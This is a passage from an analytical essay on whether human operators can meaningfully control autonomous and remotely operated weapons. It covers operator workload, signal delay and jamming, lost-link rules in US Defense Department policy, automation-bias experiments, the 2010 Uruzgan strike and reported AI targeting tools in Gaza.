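Ten is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the weapons need attention one after another. Suppose each weapon has a one-in-ten chance of needing the operator in any given minute, independently of the rest. With five weapons, two or more will need attention in the same minute about 8 per cent of the time. With ten it is 26 per cent, and with twenty 61 per cent. Combat is probably worse, since whatever makes one weapon need a decision is likely to affect others nearby. When the tanks in Just Security's example scatter, every drone in the swarm needs a new decision at the same time. An operator who could easily manage ten drones on the way to the tanks might manage only one or two on arrival.

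Armed forces want a high fan-out because remotely controlled aircraft need so many people. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that it takes at least 55 people to operate one Predator, an earlier armed American drone, which they give as another reason the United States is likely to take humans out of the loop. They also expect large numbers of small, expendable weapons to attack together as swarms. Under the staffing formula that Boulanin and colleagues borrowed from robotics, twenty vehicles with one weapon each would need 41 people, but a swarm is meant to be controlled by a very small crew.

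Greater autonomy raises the fan-out by relieving the operator of some tasks, such as flying a drone that can navigate and avoid obstacles by itself. The operator still has to judge whether a vehicle is a lawful target, and autonomy saves that time only if the machine makes the judgement instead. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise that one person can control fifty drones, meaning that one person can send them somewhere and bring them back. To assess the veto, a reviewer would need to know how many attack decisions the operator would face per minute at the busiest moment and how long a person needs for each. The reviewer should also ask how many targets the weapons can engage before a person next has to intervene, a concern that Bode and Watts credit to the researcher Maya Brehm.

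Engelsberg Ideas claims that an enemy can release swarms "faster than any person can mentally process". This is plausible for a defender facing a hundred drones that arrive together, but less obviously true for the side launching them, which can decide how many to send at once.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

Grut's conclusion is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, because the enemy's choice of speed limits how long the operator has. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for many years, considers ballistic missile engagements "too complex and time-limited" for a person to take part directly. The designers of India's ballistic missile defence system have described it as so automated that a person may be needed only to abort an interception. A veto lasting a few seconds is a weak safeguard over such a system. A ballistic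 missile has nobody on board, so a failed veto does little harm if the system really does fire only at missiles. The danger is that the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, because the operator then has the least time when the veto is most needed.

The argument is much weaker when the target is slow or fixed. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, designed an unmanned ship to follow enemy submarines for up to 90 days, and the initial design required human approval before an attack. The person supervising that ship would have plenty of time to think. An attacker has even longer to decide whether to strike a bridge or a bunker. Schmitt and Thurnher add that modern sensors can watch a possible target for long periods and wait until the risk to civilians is low, in which case the machine gives the operator more time to decide.

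People have also stopped a serious mistake when they had the time. Bode and Huelss recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly doubted a computer's warning of a nuclear missile attack. Missiles launched from the United States would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive, so he had minutes to consider whether the warning made sense. His case shows that a person can overrule a machine under extreme pressure, but not how often people succeed, and he was supervising a warning system rather than a weapon.

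Even when the target is fixed, an operator may have far less time to abort an attack than to approve it. For example, the operator may have an hour to approve a strike on a bridge but only seconds to stop it if a bus drives onto the bridge as the weapon dives. An armed force that reports only the approval time will make its control look better than it is.

Sources disagree about whether speed is unavoidable. Engelsberg Ideas argues that events are pushing people out of moment-to-moment decisions without anyone having chosen this. Bode and Huelss respond to this kind of claim that governments can decide how the technology develops and should not present any one course as inevitable. The first view fits a ship under missile attack, while the second fits an air force planning a strike on a depot. Mobile missile launchers fall between these cases because they may fire and drive away before anyone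 has reviewed the evidence. An attacker can still let such a target go, but gives up a military advantage by doing so. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes the same pressure in competition between armed forces. If only one side works at machine speed, human review is both a safeguard and a "structural disadvantage" for the other. Armed forces may give up human review for this reason, but the people it protects would still need it.

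Doubts about the veto also come from outside the campaign for a ban. In *The Concept of the Human in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller challenges common arguments against these weapons. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a critical commentary on his article, still credits him with a useful reminder that putting a human on the loop, often presented as a middle ground, does not solve every problem.

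### Can better design restore the veto?

Warning the operator earlier could help. As the table shows, a minute of warning would give the operator more than nine seconds for each of six tracks, enough for some real checks. The US Navy's Aegis air defence system has a long-range radar that was meant to give crews more time to judge. But crews lose this advantage near an enemy coast, where an aircraft can take off close to the ship. Attackers also adapt by flying lower or faster, so a navy cannot count on keeping the extra time.

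A better picture can also help by shortening the time the operator needs. Thales, which makes the Crotale, says that an infrared camera lets the operator see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, while radar shows only that something is there. With a clear image, the operator might identify in two seconds an object that they could not identify in twenty from a radar symbol. The camera helps only with objects in its view, so it is most useful against a few objects at close range.

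The weapon could also hold its fire unless a person approves the attack. If the operator didn't respond, no one in the weapon's path would be harmed, and an overloaded operator would miss targets rather than hit the wrong ones. This is a convincing answer to Grut for a strike on a fixed target, where waiting for approval usually just delays the attack. For a ship under attack, the delay may be fatal. After its friendly-fire incidents in 2003, the US military required specific authorisation before a Patriot could engage, and Hawley judged that this "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles leave so little time. Requiring approval also doesn't ensure that the operator thinks about each decision. An operator with 0.75 seconds per track will either refuse everything or approve everything, and will be strongly tempted to approve when under missile attack.

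Finally, one person could supervise the weapons as a group, deciding where they may go and what they may attack, and stopping them all with a single command. Schmitt and Thurnher expect autonomous weapons, at least for the foreseeable future, to attack only targets that meet predetermined criteria inside an area set by people. They also cite a Pentagon advisory board that wanted autonomy to reduce the mental load on operators. Group supervision does this by replacing twenty decisions with one. It works well when a problem affects the whole group, for instance when a ferry enters the area or a ceasefire begins. But if nineteen drones are attacking tanks and the twentieth is diving at an ambulance, the operator has to spot the one error and may have to abandon the whole attack to prevent it. A group stop is also useful only if the order reaches every weapon in time.

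## What distance and a lost signal do to control

An order to stop an attack has to travel back along the route that brought the operator the picture. For a Reaper whose crew sits on another continent, the route is roughly as follows:

1. The camera on the aircraft records an image.
2. A computer on board compresses the video, because the satellite link carries much less data than the camera produces.
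3. The aircraft sends the video to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station.
4. The video continues by cable to the control room, where another computer decompresses it and displays it on a screen.
5. The operator looks at the picture, decides and gives a command.
6. The command goes back by cable and satellite, and the aircraft or the weapon carries it out.

Every step takes time, and physics sets a minimum for the satellite. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at a height of 35,786 kilometres. Radio waves travel at 299,792 kilometres per second, so the trip up and down takes at least:

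(2 × 35,786) ÷ 299,792 ≈ 0.24 seconds

The picture takes 0.24 seconds to reach the ground by satellite, and the command takes another 0.24 seconds to return. Better equipment cannot shorten this 0.48-second delay. The actual path is usually longer because the aircraft and the ground station are rarely directly beneath the satellite. Sending the signal through 9,000 kilometres of cable as well, about the distance from Germany to Nevada, adds roughly 0.045 seconds each way.

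Published accounts of the Predator and Reaper often mention total delays of up to two seconds, but seldom explain how the delays were measured. If two seconds is about right, the satellite trip accounts for only a quarter of the delay, and most of the rest comes from compression, relays and decoding. A satellite 550 kilometres up would cut the trip up and down to less than 0.004 seconds but would not reduce the processing time.

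A car at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) moves 7.5 metres in half a second and 30 metres in two. If the picture and the command each take one second to arrive, the car is 15 metres ahead of its image when the operator sees it, and it moves another 15 before the command arrives. The delay doesn't affect aim at a parked lorry. If the target is moving, software on the aircraft can follow it once the operator has marked it, which largely solves the problem of aiming, but the operator still has less time to veto the strike. If a bus drives onto a bridge five seconds before impact, a two-second delay leaves three seconds to notice the bus, understand the danger and act.

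Besides delay, a remote link can suffer from limited bandwidth and an unstable signal, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists among the problems of moving robots from civilian to military settings. When the link weakens, the picture may freeze or lose detail. The operator may still be able to send commands but be unable to tell a rifle from a shovel, so control can exist in name only even before the signal is lost.

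The weapon's flight time often matters more than the delay on the link. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. Only the expert has meaningful control of the shot, and even that control depends on how long the arrow is in the air and what might change in that time. A missile may fly for twenty seconds or more, so a two-second delay is comparatively small if the crew can still divert the missile in flight.

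### What a distant operator loses and gains

The most obvious loss is field of view. A camera five kilometres from its target with a one-degree field of view shows a strip of ground about 87 metres across. Zooming out to ten degrees widens the strip to about 875 metres, but each person on the screen becomes a tenth as wide, so one camera cannot provide detail and context at once. A soldier on the spot can look around, hear voices and perhaps ask someone where a road leads.

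Distant operators also lack local knowledge. They may not know that people in a district travel before dawn or that men there commonly carry guns. They learn what friendly troops see and fear mainly through radio calls and typed messages, which other people may already have summarised.

Distance also brings considerable gains. Bode and Huelss note that every armed force has an obligation to protect its own people as far as possible, and that some writers use this as an argument for remotely controlled weapons. Safety can also improve the operator's decisions. An operator who is in no danger doesn't need to shoot first, and can keep watching, consult a colleague or a military lawyer, and hand over to a rested crew at the end of a shift. These options make it easier to fulfil the duty to verify a target, and soldiers under fire have few of them.

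Bode and Huelss count physical distance among the troubling features of remote warfare. They draw on the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who argues that soldiers may kill one another only while they impose risk on each other, and that riskless warfare removes this justification. His argument concerns the fairness of the fight and does not show that a safe operator judges targets badly. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that live pictures can reduce emotional distance by creating intimacy between operator and target, but they insist that watching differs from living through combat. Both distance and combat could distort judgement, since detachment may make killing easier and fear may make a soldier see threats that do not exist.

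### The Uruzgan strike of 2010

On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada was watching three vehicles on a main road in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. US special forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents about seven miles away. The ground commander suspected that the convoy carried fighters and ordered an airstrike, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. Stars and Stripes reported that the special forces had mistaken the vehicles for a Taliban force trying to outflank them. US helicopters fired missiles at the convoy, which was carrying civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

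Time was not the main problem, since the Predator crew followed the vehicles for more than three hours. A crewed gunship had escorted the helicopters that took off at 2.45 that morning, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). By 5.31 the gunship's commander was warning that it could stay for at most five more minutes unless it had orders to fire, according to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The Predator could stay much longer, which is one of the main advantages of a remotely flown aircraft.

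Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military investigation, found that the Predator crew had wrongly concluded that the vehicles held insurgents rushing to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes his findings that the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that the crew "ignored or downplayed" contrary information. McHale also faulted command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers and ordered a review of training.

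The Uruzgan attack, which critics of remote warfare often cite, is weak evidence that distance itself caused the error. Stars and Stripes reports that the two command posts that failed were in Afghanistan, not Nevada. A Kiowa, a helicopter with its crew on board, carried out the attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Evaluating Uruzgan Incident*. A badly briefed crew in a local aircraft might have made the same mistake.

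The case is evidence against treating human approval as a guarantee. People interpreted the video, passed on the reports, ordered the strike and fired, yet the commander who gave the order lacked information that could have changed it. The crew in Nevada were safe but still under pressure, because everyone believed that troops on the ground were about to be attacked. Distance gave the operators time to doubt, but the reports to the ground commander conveyed too little of that doubt.

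### Why jamming favoured drones that finish alone

The Predator crew had a working link throughout. In Ukraine, both sides try to jam each other's drones by transmitting radio noise that drowns out the signal between drone and pilot. Many of these drones are cheap first-person-view (FPV) aircraft, which a pilot flies into the target using video from an on-board camera. The link tends to be weakest near the end of the attack, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers. A pilot may find and choose a target but lose the video seconds before impact.

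In 2024 a senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made systems that let drones reach targets without a pilot's steering. Jamming had made manually flown drones less effective, according to the report, which was carried by The Christian Science Monitor. According to Trench Art, a publication on the war, large-scale use of AI for the final approach began in 2025 for short-range FPV drones and in 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said of a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

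Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person still selects the target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly finds that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

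Operators of some drones already do less. The operator of the American-designed Hornet only approves targets that the drone designates, according to Euromaidan Press. Such a drone is hard to jam because it doesn't need a fast, uninterrupted connection, only one that lasts long enough for the operator to approve a target. Control then depends on how good the picture is at that moment and how long the operator spends looking at it.

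### What the operator can no longer change

An intercepted video feed shows a drone locking on to its target and continuing after it loses its signal (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*). Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, describes drones that can complete a mission after losing contact with the operator (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

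By the time such a drone is flying without a link, its pilot has chosen the target and the rough place and time of the attack, and has judged the attack lawful. The pilot can no longer correct a mistaken identification or respond to anything new. If the drone flies at 25 metres per second and loses its link 500 metres from the target, it flies alone for twenty seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 metres, enough to come out of a house and reach the vehicle under attack. A soldier in the vehicle could also climb out and surrender.

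Someone who fires an ordinary homing missile accepts the same kind of gap. Final guidance may carry out the pilot's intention better than manual flight, because a jammed drone without it still carries explosives and could come down on someone the pilot never meant to hurt. This is a good argument for guidance that stays on the chosen object, but it fails if the software switches from a tank to a nearby tractor, because the drone is then attacking something that no person chose. Tests therefore need to measure how often the lock stays on the right object through smoke, past obstacles and among similar vehicles. Counting hits would not be enough, because a hit on the tractor might be recorded as a success.

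Devitt argues that an arrow with automatic stabilisers follows human intent without being under human control. The same is true of a drone that keeps following its pilot's choice after its signal is jammed.

### Four possible rules for a lost link

Designers and commanders have to decide before launch what the weapon does when its link fails. The table compares four options and their effects on human control.

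| Rule | What people have decided | What the operator can no longer do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The route or place to go back to | Attack | The weapon may bring a live warhead back to its own side, or lack the range |
| Abort | How and where the weapon gives up | Attack | Jamming protects the enemy, and the weapon may still fall on someone |
| Continue to the chosen target | The particular object or place to hit | Call off the attack | The situation may change before impact |
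| Choose a new target | The target profile and perhaps the area and time | Know or veto what the weapon hits | Nobody has judged the actual target |

Returning and aborting preserve the rule that a weapon attacks nothing without a person's current approval. Both suit a reusable aircraft such as the Reaper better than a small attack drone, which may be unable to fly home or land safely. A weapon with enough fuel could also circle and wait for the link to recover. Devitt supports withdrawal in some cases, because a drone that normally combines its own camera with intelligence reports and a human check may have too little basis for an attack with only the camera.

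Under the third rule, how much control the operator keeps depends on the target. A bridge will still be where the operator saw it, though people may have driven onto it. A car may have moved, and its passengers may have changed. Devitt raises the possibility that a weapon could abort by itself if a child walked into the targeted building. A machine that can only call off an attack adds a safeguard, since a mistaken abort spares the target. Devitt also imagines a weapon that chooses which corner of the building to hit to reduce harm. That is harder to accept as human control because the machine is weighing harm to some people against harm to others.

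The fourth rule turns a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one when nobody can supervise it. Russian drones over Kyiv may be an example. On 2 December 2026, the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that jamming over the city had forced them to select targets with on-board systems (*Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). He also warned that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them (*Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*, Stanovych, 2026).

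The two descriptions may refer to different behaviour. A drone that dives on whatever is beneath it does not select a target, while one whose software picks out a vehicle or building performs both critical functions. Beskrestnov also speaks for one side in the war, and only an examination of the drones could establish what their software does. Either way, the people who launched them no longer control who is hit, and jamming that protects the intended target may endanger people elsewhere.

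Under mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, commanders state the purpose and limits of an operation and trust subordinates to act on their own. Some armed forces might cite this practice to defend giving a weapon more freedom when it loses its link. Hepworth and colleagues want to adapt mission command to machines, but they judge that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. A drone that has lost contact also cannot reconsider its orders as a soldier would.

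### The clause in the American directive

In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles and aircraft. If communications failed or became degraded, the weapon must not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised operator had already selected them. This permitted the third rule in the table and ruled out the fourth, so a drone could continue to the tank its pilot had chosen but couldn't look for another.

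The January 2023 version omits the clause. The Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon keeps part of its effect, because such a weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A weapon designed to find a new target after losing contact would count as autonomous and normally need approval from senior officials. The practical change may be modest, since the old clause did not cover weapons already classed as autonomous, but designers no longer have a plain instruction about what must not happen when the signal fails.

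The 2023 text has a more general safeguard. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". If the link is down, the weapon can't obtain that input, so it must terminate. But a lost link doesn't by itself trigger this rule. A weapon that can still reach a target inside the permitted area and time may continue the attack, unless the commander has made a working link one of the limits.

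Another change in 2023 made some supervised weapons more dependent on their links. The 2012 directive exempted certain defensive weapons from senior review only if people were located with them. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted that directive, explains in *NOTEWORTHY* that this gave people physical control, for example to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Scharre notes that the new version drops this condition. It allows, for instance, a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed ship without senior review, even though nobody would be aboard to shut it down if the connection failed.

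An enemy may try to take over a link instead of cutting it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the new directive deleted a phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The criticism of the wording is fair, but the directive still requires designs that guard against unauthorised interference.

Congress may add to these rules. A Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Manual control of a remote weapon depends on the link, so the requirement would be incomplete without a rule for when the link is lost.

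### When the signal comes back

A data link under attack may cut in and out. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a circling munition that loses its link, after which its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the signal returns for a moment, or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software immediately restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off.

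Oktenli's remedy is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The weapon would lose permission as soon as a required condition failed, and would regain it only after good data had persisted for some time, an independent source had confirmed the data, an operator had approved again, or some combination of these. An earlier approval would also lapse if the target track or the weapon's position estimate had changed. Engineers apply the same principle to thermostats, which switch on and off at different temperatures so that the heating doesn't flip back and forth.

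If a weapon must not attack after losing its signal, an enemy could protect any place by jamming it continuously. Oktenli replies that the weapon could still navigate, keep watching and hold its track, and that it might still be allowed to attack some classes of target if several on-board sensors agreed. Navigating, watching and tracking keep the weapon useful without letting it attack. Attacking when the sensors agree would mean doing so without current human approval, so it needs a separate justification, which is easier to find for a radar far from any town than for a vehicle on a road. Jamming does give all other targets some protection, and commanders have to accept that if they want to keep the human veto.

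Even a fresh approval depends on how well the operator understands the situation. After losing the picture for a minute, the operator may find that the vehicles have moved and that the weapon still marks one of them as the target. Before approving, the operator has to establish whether it is the same vehicle as before.

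## Whether the operator can understand and question the machine

An operator with a clear picture and plenty of time can still approve a machine's mistake. To catch it, the operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding it and anticipating what it will do next. The operator also needs some knowledge of how the machine reaches its conclusions and where it tends to go wrong. Both are hard to maintain when the machine is nearly always right, because the operator then spends most of the job agreeing with it.

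### How supervision decays

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, a failing psychologists call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that it arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency is partly a sensible way to ration attention, since an automated task, unlike a manual one, usually doesn't go wrong as soon as the operator neglects it.

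Giving operators less to do may not help. Their minds wander during a quiet watch, and when an alarm sounds they have to work out the whole situation again before the time to decide runs out.

Operators also lose skill when a computer does the classifying. Someone who has classified radar tracks by hand knows what a doubtful one looks like. After years of approving the computer's classifications, that person has less to compare them with, and a recruit who has never done the job by hand has nothing. Since the computer handles the easy cases, operators get the least practice at the work they will have to do when it fails.

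Operators may also misunderstand how the machine classifies objects. A score such as "tank, 94 per cent" may only measure how closely the image resembles the pictures of tanks in the software's training data, but an operator could easily read it as a 94 per cent chance that the object is a lawful target. If the training data included few pictures of farm machinery, the software might also give a combine harvester a high score.

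All of this contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The bias produces errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation despite other evidence against it.

### An unreliable assistant in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

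The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. The table shows average correct responses; the middle row was calculated by subtraction from the published averages.

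| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score but added errors in the cases where the machine was wrong, which are the only cases where a veto matters. An armed force that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that its operators and machines worked well together.

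The participants were students playing a kind of game, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained crew would make these errors. It is much better evidence of what causes them. Both groups faced the same events on the same instruments, so general inattention can't explain the difference between them.

The students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was really 94. People can evidently fail to check a machine even when they doubt it. Students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

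Professional pilots make such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-style "glass cockpit" crews and found that pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. So after a mistaken attack, an operator might honestly report having checked evidence that never appeared on the screen.

### One thousand recommendations

Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 targets and five of them are wrong. The operator properly checks one recommendation in five and spots half of the errors among those checked. On average, the number of errors that pass is:

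1,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 4.5

The operator has removed half an error.

The operator's own experience is also misleading. The 200 checked recommendations contain one error on average, and the operator notices it half the time, which works out to one noticed error in every 2,000 recommendations. The true error rate is one in 200. The machine therefore seems to the operator ten times as reliable as it is, and checking seems like wasted effort.

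Even if the operator checked all 1,000 recommendations with the same skill, an average of 2.5 of the five errors would still pass. At two minutes per check, the work would take 33 hours instead of just under seven. Knowing where errors are likely would help more. If four of the five errors fell within the 200 recommendations that the operator checked, the operator would catch two on average without spending more time.

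Operators can become worse at checking a machine as it becomes more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine may still be safer overall. If it made one error in 1,000 and the operator never checked it, one error would pass instead of 4.5. But the operator would then have control in name only, and the safety would come entirely from the machine.

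### Too much trust and too little

Warning operators to trust the machine less can prevent errors, but it may also lead them to refuse sound recommendations. Suppose that after such a warning the operator checks everything, stops four of the five errors, and refuses 5 per cent of the 995 sound recommendations. The warning has then prevented 3.5 more errors but caused about 50 wrong refusals. That may be well worth it for strikes on supply depots, but not for a ship under missile attack.

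Psychologists call this opposite error algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own less reliable judgement. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes as an example, because its crew went against what their own system indicated. A warning changes how readily operators reject recommendations, but doesn't help them tell good ones from bad ones. Only better evidence, more time or more skill can reduce both errors together.

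In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both errors among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst offered advice that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

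People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent probability of changing an answer after AI advice. The probability was 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that novices are averse to AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more strike a better balance.

That reading goes somewhat beyond the data, because some of the advice was right and changing an answer was sometimes correct. The experts may have judged the advice better, or they may just have been more stubborn. The results on accuracy support the reading better. Among participants who had done badly in practice and had less reason to trust themselves, accurate use of the AI's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

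Distrust also made people less responsive to evidence. Participants with above-average trust in AI followed its advice more often if they had read that it had been extensively tested. For those with below-average trust, this information mattered less than their general opinion of the technology. An operator who has learned only to be suspicious may therefore ignore the test results that should determine how much to rely on a particular machine.

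In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They analysed errors only in the easier trials, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

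The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or machine, was well tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). Testing made little difference to the civilians.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military education was the cause. The cadets were volunteers, they were better at the task from the start, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the trial counts, this figure appears to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence of widespread aversion.

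In both experiments, participants made their own identification before seeing any advice, but an operator approving a computer's list sees the machine's answer first. Automation bias could well be stronger there, because the operator has no earlier judgement to defend. Identifying ten aircraft in a survey also can't reproduce the boredom of a long watch or the fear of an incoming missile.

### Approval on a large scale: the target lists in Gaza

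The best-known dispute about hurried approval concerns software that proposes targets rather than weapons that attack by themselves. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes two Israeli systems used in Gaza, where a human nominally stays in the loop. The Gospel generates lists of buildings to attack. Lavender scores people on the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the threshold above which someone can be marked as a target.

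In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described personally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported the investigation's further claims that the list had at one point included as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

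The Israeli military replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that officers must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the reply describes the rules and the source described what he or she did. An army can require its officers to make an independent examination and still give them only 20 seconds to do it.

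The denial that the software identifies people is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch found a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

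Twenty seconds may also not have been typical, since the figure comes from one person's description of their own habit. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, consider the early reports that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect", and attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, the most important human decision was the choice of threshold, which an officer reviewing a single name could not change.

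Israel uses software to help produce targets quickly. Human Rights Watch reports that Israeli officers have said publicly that the tools generate in days as many targets as once took much longer. Nobody outside the military has established how long reviewers usually spent on each name, how many names they rejected or which strikes followed from the lists. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy.

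If the claim of 20 seconds per name is true, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour per name, the same list would take 18,500 hours. If "90 per cent accurate" means that one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes.

The content of the check matters more than its length. Confirming that a target is male would exclude women but would not identify male civilians, even if the reviewer spent an hour on it. According to Longreads, officers were not required to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for the machine's choice. Without those, a reviewer has no basis for disagreeing with the score.

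The scores are also easy to misunderstand. The tool in the 2023 presentation learned from people whom the military already suspected and then searched the rest of the population for similar characteristics. Human Rights Watch points to a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, which suggests that these characteristics might include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians fleeing a bombardment also change phones and addresses, so they could receive high scores too. An officer may take a high score as evidence that someone is a fighter, when it measures only how closely that person resembles existing suspects.

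Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of similar software, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines sensor data and helps identify targets. It gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. When an American army corps used Maven earlier, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, the later group had about a hundredth of the working time for each. Much of the work saved may have been clerical work that never protected anyone, but the published figures don't show how much of the saving came from spending less time checking targets.

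### Which remedies have worked

Skitka's second experiment tested several popular remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Some students heard only that they could verify the aid's instructions, while others heard that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

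| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about automation bias as well | 2.59 |

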